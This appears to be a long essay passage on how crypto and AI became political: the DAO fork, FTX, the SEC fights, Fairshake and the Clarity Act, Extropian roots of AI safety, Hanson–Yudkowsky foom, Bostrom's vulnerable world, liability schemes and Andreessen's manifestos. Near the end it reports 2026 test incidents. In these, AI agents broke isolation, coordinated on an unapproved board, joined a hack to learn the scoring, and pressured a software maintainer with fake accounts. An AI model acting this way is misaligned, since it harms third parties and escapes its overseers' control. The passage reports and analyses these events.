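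The fund's rules locked the stolen ether for about four weeks, leaving time for debate. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's main inventor, supported changing the network's software to move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Opponents replied that a record people could rewrite when they disliked the result was no better than a bank's. In an informal poll most votes favored the change, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On July 20 most miners adopted it. A minority kept running the old version, in which the attacker kept the money and which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

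The reversal shows that a decentralized record depends on the people who agree to use it, and that a small group of developers can greatly influence them. Unlike when a bank reverses a payment, nobody could force the dissenters to accept the change, and they kept their coins. Decentralization in this case gave people a right to leave, but the system still relied on human judgment, which most of the community wanted somebody to exercise once the loss was large enough.

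### FTX

Most people who buy cryptocurrency never use it the way Nakamoto described. Keeping a private key safe is difficult, and nobody can replace a lost one, so most buyers leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades and stores them. FTX, run from the Bahamas by Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. It had secretly let Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, Alameda Research, use its customers' deposits. In early November a news report revealed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay, and it filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with about $8 billion missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

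Until then Bankman-Fried had been the industry's best-known advocate of regulation. He testified to Congress, gave tens of millions of dollars to candidates, and backed a Senate bill to put much of the market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversees derivatives. In October 2022 he suggested licensing some websites that people use to access decentralized finance, the trading and lending services that run as smart contracts. Committed libertarians in the industry were furious. They saw a large exchange trying to burden its decentralized competitors, which is the behavior that the theory of regulatory capture predicts. Days after the bankruptcy Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that regulators "make everything worse" and that his support for them had been public relations.

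As defenders of cryptocurrency point out, FTX was an old-fashioned fraud by a central intermediary, and Bitcoin kept working throughout. But this means the industry had rebuilt the kind of institution it meant to replace, without the supervision. Rules helped some customers: Japan required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money from February 2023, long before most others got anything back. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, though they missed the large rise in prices since then.

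### The fight with the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American investment markets. Under a 1946 Supreme Court test, people have generally bought a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Whoever sells a security must register and publish information about it. In 2017 the SEC applied this test to the DAO and concluded that its tokens were securities, partly because investors had relied on the people who promoted and ran it.

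The test gave decentralization a commercial value. If no particular person or group runs a network, people who buy its token are not relying on anyone's efforts, and the token may fall outside the SEC's rules. Decentralization had gone from a political hope to a legal defense, which gave companies a reason to call their projects decentralized whether or not they were.

Gary Gensler, whom Joe Biden appointed to lead the SEC in 2021, argued that most tokens were securities and that existing law was clear enough. The SEC was already suing Ripple, a payments company, and in June 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, for operating without registration. Coinbase had asked the agency in 2022 to write rules for digital assets, and the SEC refused. The industry complained of "regulation by enforcement". It had a point, since a company cannot plan around rules it learns by losing a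 lawsuit. The law was also hard to predict, as a federal judge found in 2023 that some of Ripple's sales were illegal and others were not. But clear rules would also have let large exchanges sell to cautious banks and pension funds, customers the cypherpunks had never wanted.

### Fairshake

In 2023 the industry set up Fairshake, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fairshake's chief backers were Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which held large investments in cryptocurrency. The SEC was suing Coinbase and Ripple. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Molly White, a software engineer and critic of the industry who tracks its political money, put crypto's spending on the 2024 elections at $130 million.

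Fairshake's only issue was cryptocurrency, but its advertisements rarely mentioned it. It worked with both parties, through one affiliate that supported Republicans and another that supported Democrats. In the California Senate primary in March 2024, it spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democratic critic of big banks, who lost. In Ohio it spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC. It also spent about $10 million each on the Democratic Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won. It spent smaller sums on many races whose outcome was hardly in doubt.

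Fairshake claimed afterwards that it had won 91% of its races and that Brown would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". The win rate is poor evidence of its influence because backing certain winners raises it, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Brown's defeat is not much better evidence. Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points and Brown lost by less than four, so he might have lost without the advertisements. The money may have mattered more by frightening members of Congress. A member who has no strong view on cryptocurrency, and whose voters have none, gains little by opposing a fund that can spend $10 million on an opponent.

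### The laws it asked for

Trump had promised a Bitcoin conference in July 2024 that he would fire Gensler. After the election the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and Trump appointed Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, to run the agency. In March 2025 he ordered the government to keep the bitcoin it had confiscated from criminals as a strategic reserve and promised not to sell it. Many holders welcomed this, although Nakamoto had designed bitcoin to work without a government's support.

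The industry's main success in Congress was the Genius Act, which Trump signed in July 2025 after 102 House Democrats joined Republicans in voting for it. It regulates stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each token, publish their reserves monthly, and check their customers under anti-money-laundering law. They must also be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order from a court or agency. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called this a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The rules are lighter than banking law, but a private company that issues claims on dollars, backs them with government debt and freezes them when lawfully ordered is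 close to the opposite of what May had in mind. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, linked the law to the dozens of friendly lawmakers whom the industry had helped elect in 2024.

The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, which would settle who regulates the rest of crypto. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, it would divide the market between the SEC and the CFTC. A token could move to the CFTC once its network was certified as a "mature blockchain system", and some decentralized finance would be exempt. The House passed a version in July 2025. In NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics said the industry wanted the CFTC as its regulator because that agency is far smaller and would be less strict, which industry executives denied.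 The critics describe an industry trying to choose its regulator, which fits Stigler's theory of regulation. Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, argued that "whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated."

On September 15, 2026, a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, 49 to 50, with 60 votes needed. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, along with four Republicans. The main obstacle was Trump's own cryptocurrency business. Gallego and the Republican Thom Tillis had proposed barring federal elected officials and judges from issuing or sponsoring digital assets, but the White House had not responded days before the vote, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat and longtime ally of the industry, urged colleagues to support the bill hours before voting against it, Sledge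 (2026) reported in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill*. Fairshake's spending had won goodwill among Democrats, but not enough to make them vote for a bill that did not restrict the president's business.

The November midterms weakened the industry further. Crypto groups spent about $170 million, nearly three-quarters of it to help Republicans. About $64 million of the total went to keeping Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake could still say it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to losers. Democrats take over Congress in January, and the Clarity Act expires on January 3, 2027 unless it passes first. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu,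 2026) still described it as pending in mid-November. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) cited a study by the exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research that considered passage before the deadline possible but unlikely.

### Balaji Srinivasan and the network state

The investor Balaji Srinivasan became known for a 2013 talk on Silicon Valley's "ultimate exit" from the United States, in which he called the country "the Microsoft of nations". He argued that technology was overtaking the "Paper Belt": Washington's laws, Boston's universities, New York's publishing and Los Angeles's entertainment. He later developed the idea of a network state, an online community that raises money, buys land in scattered places and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. He was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and then chief technology officer of Coinbase,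 both of which later helped fund Fairshake.

In early 2017 Srinivasan deleted his old Twitter posts. The historian Quinn Slobodian recounts in Project Syndicate that Trump's advisers, with help from Peter Thiel, were then considering him to lead the Food and Drug Administration. Somebody else got the job, and Srinivasan published his book *The Network State* in 2022. He therefore pursued both exit and power, as opportunities arose.

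Slobodian concludes that leading techno-libertarians oppose the state only when it isn't enriching them. This seems too harsh a reading of 2017, since a man who thinks drug approval is too slow might sincerely want to run the agency and loosen its rules. Deleting the posts is harder to defend on principle. Slobodian's argument is stronger on government contracts. Thiel wrote in 2009 that libertarians must find "an escape from politics in all its forms", but his company Palantir came to draw nearly half its revenue from public money.

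### What AI campaigners copied

In December 2024 Trump named the venture capitalist David Sacks to a new White House post covering both AI and cryptocurrency. Venture capitalists invest in both industries, and the appointment gave the two a single advocate in the administration.

Campaign money followed in 2025 with Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz was a founding donor to both Leading the Future and Fairshake, and the political strategist Josh Vlasto worked for both. Leading the Future also adopted Fairshake's method of using a large, well-publicized fund, focusing on a single issue, and running separate arms for Republicans and Democrats.

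Crypto's campaign spending and the AI industry's copy of it both fared poorly in 2026. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side crypto and AI groups supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The method may also suit AI less well than crypto. Fairshake could frighten politicians easily in 2024 because few voters cared which agency regulated tokens, so a candidate had little to gain by fighting back. A candidate whose voters worry about their jobs, or about what chatbots tell their children, has more reason to make the industry's money an issue.

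## Libertarian futurists who first argued that AI could be catastrophic

The Extropians, to whom Timothy May predicted the decline of the state in 1993, included several people who later warned that AI could kill everyone. Nick Szabo, Wei Dai and Hal Finney, whose ideas or code went into Bitcoin, moved in the same circle as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson, who began much of today's argument about AI catastrophe. The mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The Extropians' circle had a long dispute about this idea, and both sides held libertarian assumptions.

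### From the Extropians to AI safety

The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell founded the movement in the late 1980s. They chose its name as the opposite of entropy, and hoped that technology would overcome aging and death. Their magazine grew into a mailing list with an outlook "extremely hostile to the State", and especially to taxes, according to The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species*. The Observer's cover story on them (1995) traced their politics to Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and summed up their attitude to the hole in the ozone layer as "We'll fix it." Governments had already agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible.

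Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. In a June 1999 message, *Re: Nextropians*, he compared the loss of its early archive to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The next year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that anything so intelligent would also act well. He soon decided that a machine could be very good at achieving its goals and still have goals that no person would want. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether such a mind would be "helpful or hostile" and how to design a benevolent one. He later gave the example of an AI that learns to value happiness from pictures of smiling people and ends up filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

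The institute was the first organization devoted to the dangers of AI. Thiel, a libertarian investor, matched $100,000 in donations to it in 2006 and became one of its main backers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that hiring a professor and writing software had done little for the institute's credibility, but that support from famous people such as Thiel had helped. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Thiel through the institute's annual conference. He became an early investor in the company, which was one of the first to pursue the kind of AI the institute warned about.

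Members of the old list still disagree about the future of AI. In January 2026, More and Yudkowsky debated it online with two other veterans, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself at explosive speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which each invention helps many people make the next.

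Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He doubted that this could work, citing the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to build better ones. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

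He then listed what determines how far a winner gets ahead. The gap widens if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if ideas leak, or if competitors share standards or buy parts from one another. People who fear a single dominant AI therefore have reason to want ideas to leak.

Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions had not changed the inventor's brain. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that understood its own design could improve its own ability to make improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, progress speeds up, and if it leads to less than one, progress dies out. In a reactor, an average of 1.0006 can double neutron output in a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky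 did not insist that an AI would improve this abruptly, and thought that a rise lasting two years would pose the same problem.

Hanson answered that many things speed each other up, but that other limits usually keep growth steady. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought far too little to take over the world. Matching the combined capacity of ten billion people would take about 33 doublings from the level of one person. Yudkowsky objected that minds do not add up this way. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one human can.

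Yudkowsky and Hanson came closest to agreeing on what divided them when they discussed whether one AI's improvements would spread to others. Yudkowsky observed that AI programs of the time could not share what they had learned, because each stored its knowledge in its own way. He therefore expected an AI's improvements to stay inside it and compound. Hanson thought this was true of academic prototypes but not of commercial software, whose makers converge on common standards. He expected AI to depend more on accumulated knowledge than on brilliant design, and to need to inherit much of what humanity already knew. If so, he wrote, it is hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

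In that case Hanson was content to rely on ordinary institutions. Property rights would let AIs and people trade, and developers would have to show that they could pay for any harm, perhaps through insurance, as he thought the owners of pit bulls should. Yudkowsky objected that even if no AI outran the others, all of them together might outrun humanity and then agree to cut slow and useless humans out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would not risk them by robbing people. History gives only limited support for this reply, since European settlers kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from Native Americans.

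Both men thought policy should be decided by how far one AI project could leap ahead of the rest. Hanson conceded that if most researchers shared Yudkowsky's view, governments would probably regulate AI severely, "like nukes today". When Yudkowsky asked what he would do if one project really could leap ahead, Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. Yudkowsky called himself "strongly individualistic" and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew what was best for him. He refused to build libertarianism into an AI only because he thought programmers had no right to impose their own philosophy on everyone. The two men had similar values but disagreed about whether AI would spread power, which techno-libertarians usually assume it will.

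Neither prediction has turned out quite right. Hanson was right that AI would inherit a huge amount of human knowledge, since today's models learn it from human writing. Most models also share a basic design that Google researchers published in 2017, and rivals copy one another's advances within months. But he expected a market of specialized systems, whereas a single model now writes software, translates and answers medical questions, which is closer to the general learner Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that this generality arrived earlier than he expected, from neural networks, a method he had scorned. Labs are now trying to build the kind of AI the two men argued about most, one that improves its own design without human researchers.

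### The vulnerable world

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would concentrate power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the danger of technology that spreads power too widely. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

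His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but the physicists who first thought of a chain reaction could not have known bombs would be so hard to make. If they were easy to make, a few people would use them out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method.

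The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom called its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

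- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most unpopular crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thought that changing people's motives would achieve little. If one person in a million belongs to the destructive few, there are about 8,000 of them. Nobody knows how many it would take to cause a catastrophe, so he treated one, ten, a hundred and a thousand as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, halving the group to 4,000 lowers the risk by only about 8%. He also thought that stopping all research would itself be a disaster, but he favored slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This is close to Vitalik Buterin's later d/acc proposal, which favors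 defensive and decentralizing technologies.

That left policing and world government. Bostrom imagined every person wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software watched for suspicious behavior and alerted officers. He estimated that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. States would also need a global authority able to overrule them, because one country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, could endanger everyone. Governments would have to build all this in advance, since a dangerous discovery might leave them only days to react.

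Few remedies would appeal less to techno-libertarians than the surveillance and world government that Bostrom discussed. The cypherpunks wanted to make surveillance impossible, and Barlow denied that governments had any authority over the internet. Bostrom did not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis was true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He also warned that surveillance could protect despots, and that political progress might end permanently if a bad ideology captured a world government.

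Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018). He had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's and another former Extropian, had found no strong trend either. Hanson also thought that Bostrom had looked for neglected benefits of government without looking for neglected harms, and that extreme cases are a poor basis for law. The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery, which would not appear in the data until someone had made it.

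The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about releasing open-weight AI models. Open release helps rivals keep up, so it reduces the risk if the main danger is one lab or one system taking control. But it increases the risk if the main danger is a model that helps any of thousands of people make a pandemic virus. Spreading power doesn't protect against the rare person who wants to use it to kill, though a techno-libertarian can reasonably say that it protects against tyranny.

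### Which danger to fear more

Yudkowsky eventually accepted a strong state. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should track sales of advanced chips and be willing to bomb a data center that violated the halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued that international monitors should oversee any collection of more than about eight of the best chips of 2024.

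A limit on computing power demands less of ordinary people than Bostrom's freedom tags. Advanced chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them, so inspectors can monitor buildings instead of everyone. But researchers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time, or governments would also have to restrict research. Yudkowsky and Soares favored restricting research too, which brings their plan closer to Bostrom's.

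Hanson has continued to doubt the risk. In Hanson (2022), *Foom update*, he argued that people usually learn to control powerful things only once they have examples, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have planned usefully for controlling cars or international courts. His argument is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for machines that do not exist. But it also implies that serious work on control should begin once examples arrive, and there are now many capable AI systems to study.

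Thiel came to fear the state more than the technology. He first said that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist in January 2018, in a conversation at Stanford with the investor Reid Hoffman, and added that China's Communist Party hated crypto and loved AI. On this view, AI helps central authorities watch and plan, so a libertarian has reason to worry about who controls it. By 2025 he worried more about the people who wanted to stop AI. That June he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the usual answer to every existential risk is a single world government, which in the case of AI would control all the computers.

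That autumn Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, and recordings reached the press. He argued that in this century a tyrant would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. As an example, he named "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and to Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once funded.

Apart from its theology, the argument is serious, and Bostrom had already granted much of it. A government strong enough to stop every dangerous project would be hard to remove. But this has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and both dangers could be real. The argument also fits awkwardly with Thiel's business, since Palantir, which he co-founded, sells data analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. When Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was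 helping to build, Thiel replied only that he did not think this was what he was doing.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Some people who oppose both leaving AI labs unregulated and creating a powerful regulator propose making developers pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works mainly on climate policy (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), has developed the idea furthest. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Those activities fall under strict liability, which means that people must pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful. For most other activities in the United States, victims must prove negligence (Weil, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*).

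Strict liability alone is not enough, because a company can go bankrupt. In the earlier example, a lab worth $50 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If further testing cost $200 million and halved that chance, it would save society an expected $500 million but the lab only $25 million, so the lab would skip it.

Compulsory insurance gives a lab a financial reason to test before anything goes wrong. If the law requires $500 billion of cover, an insurer that breaks even will charge about $500 million without the testing and $250 million with it. The testing costs $200 million and cuts the premium by $250 million, so the lab tests. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

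No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, though. American nuclear plants must carry insurance, but the law caps the whole industry's liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion, so cover of $500 billion is a generous assumption. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, so that the lab pays for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happens.

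In the example, the uninsured half of the damage is $500 billion, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of it has an expected cost of $500 million. Suppose the same weaknesses also cause a small accident 2% of the time, such as an AI agent that escapes its operators and does $10 million of damage before they stop it. Punitive damages of $25 billion would then cost the lab an expected $500 million (2% of $25 billion). If testing halves the chance of both kinds of event, the results are as follows, leaving out the insurer's profit and the lab's own losses in a catastrophe.

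| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Lab under strict liability only | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Lab with $500 billion of insurance | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Lab with insurance and punitive damages | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

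With both measures, the lab gains as much from testing as society does. But the method works only if near misses are fairly common. If they happened less than 1% of the time, the damages would have to exceed $50 billion, more than the lab could pay. American courts also limit punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 2,500 times as large. Weil's plan would probably need new legislation.

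One objection is that the lab might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A cheap filter that stopped small, embarrassing accidents would save it a great deal of money and remove the warnings that everyone else relies on. Weil agreed, in a reply under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that this is a real problem. He proposes setting high damages only for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is sound in principle, but courts would have to judge how these accidents are connected to a kind that has never happened.

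Hanson suggested a simpler formula in June 2023, partly in response to calls for a pause in AI development. Damages would be (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed minimum, *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs helped to cause the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement and an AI's resistance to its owner's control. If *H* and *M* were each $10 million and *F* were 3, an accident with five signs would cost the developer about $4.9 billion. A court would count the signs instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but someone would have to make the hard choices of *M* and *F* in advance. Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023) reports that its writer at first saw the plan as a near-total ban on human-level AI.

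Other supporters of liability see a smaller role for it. The policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) answered in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that labs impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most about the models, as Hayek might have wanted.

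Liability should appeal to techno-libertarians because it fits permissionless innovation. Compulsory insurance is harder for them to accept because a lab that could not find an insurer could not release its model. The lab would still need permission, though from a company with its own money at stake rather than from an official.

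## Andreessen's manifestos and effective accelerationism

In June 2023, ten weeks after Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI will save the world", the best-known case for doing the opposite. During those weeks, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to a US Senate committee that the government license powerful models, and the heads of the leading labs had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

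### The two essays

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that human intelligence produced science, medicine and a vast rise in living standards, and that AI can add to that intelligence cheaply. He expected every child to have a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He then dismissed four fears about AI, that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality, but accepted a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things.

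Andreessen argues that AI is a computer program that people own and control. Because evolution has not given it a drive to survive, he says, it will not decide to kill anyone, and people who claim otherwise cannot name a test that would prove them wrong. He thinks their fear still influences legislators, and that the large companies that stand to gain from restrictions will end up shaping them. He accepts that criminals will misuse AI, but says their crimes are already illegal and defenders can use AI too. Since AI is only mathematics and code, he argues, stopping its spread would take a government that monitored every computer. He also warns that if Western countries hesitate, China's Communist Party will take the lead and export AI as a means of controlling populations.

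Andreessen wanted big companies and startups to build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. But he also wanted governments to work with companies on defensive uses of AI and on making Western AI dominant, even inside China. For this he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." A strict techno-libertarian would find this role for government hard to accept.

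*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen (2023) published that October, presented the case as more than a hundred short statements, most beginning "We believe". He restated Hayek's argument against central planning and made a much stronger moral claim, that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

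Andreessen called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto condemns socialism, central planning and a universal basic income, so it is hard to call it anything but political. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), still stands by the essay and reissued its podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on January 1, 2026.

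### Whether AI can have aims

Andreessen wrote that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he meant that AI has no feelings or desires like an animal's, he may well be right, but the argument for catastrophe does not need them. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it reliably picks moves that lead to winning. The argument depends on whether a system chooses steps toward an outcome, and which steps it chooses. Almost any outcome is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system might seek both, even with no hostility toward people.

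The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when listing its benefits and as mere code when discussing its dangers. Andreessen could fairly answer that the compassion is only useful behavior with no feeling behind it, but harmful behavior would not require feeling either.

The toaster comparison was easier to defend in 2023, when chatbots mostly answered questions. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive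 seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute was running a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that the model attacked just as often when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person.

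Andreessen's defenders can point out that people set these tasks, that the British test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and that the institute says no harm resulted. None of the agents tried to kill anyone. This supports his view that people are responsible for what AI does, but it is much weaker support for his claim that people control it, because the agents used means nobody had asked for and the engineers found out afterwards.

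### Whether anyone can test a prediction of catastrophe

Andreessen asked people who predict catastrophe what would falsify their hypothesis, and how anyone would know a danger zone was near. These are good questions, because if no evidence could count against a prediction, its supporters could use it to justify any restriction.

Researchers can't test human extinction by experiment, but they can test the steps that would lead to it. They can measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, deceives its operators, or escapes a sealed test environment. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that some of these steps are possible, but not that the whole chain is, since it also requires a system that can defeat every human response. Regulators could meet Andreessen's challenge by stating in advance which test results would trigger which limits.

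Andreessen's own optimism fails the same test. He wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and he extended this claim to an AI that could do all human work, which no existing economy can confirm. His best reply is that people have panicked about new technologies before, including electric lighting, cars and radio. He cited the Pessimists Archive, which collects such panics, as proof that they follow a pattern.

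Jacobs asked in his notes whether anyone had ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm. The physician Alice Hamilton did in 1925, when she warned that leaded gasoline would poison people. The industry prevailed, and the United States did not finish phasing out leaded gasoline for cars until 1996. The larger problem with the historical record is that it includes only technologies whose failures civilization survived.

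### The cost of delay

Andreessen's claim about delay deserves attention even though he calls it "murder." About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. Regulators are seldom blamed when people die waiting for a useful drug, so they tend to be too cautious. Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum agrees with Andreessen on this, though he disagrees with him about AI. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) criticized American drug regulators for blocking and delaying medicines, and listed slow approvals of Covid and malaria vaccines among the harms.

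The same arithmetic can also favor delay. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay that led to six million deaths would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death on earth, the delay would only have to cut that chance by more than 0.75 points. Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average. If the chance is 5%, the delay would have to remove more than 1.5% of that risk in the first case and 15% in the second.

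Andreessen's side can reasonably reply that the medicines lost to a pause are much more certain than the safety gained. Nobody has shown that waiting a year would remove any of the danger, and a rival country might use the year to catch up. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on what people would do with the time, and much of his criticism would be fair if nobody learned anything. But he wrote as if every rule delayed every use of AI. A requirement to test the most capable new models for a few months need not delay self-driving cars or a hospital that is using last year's model.

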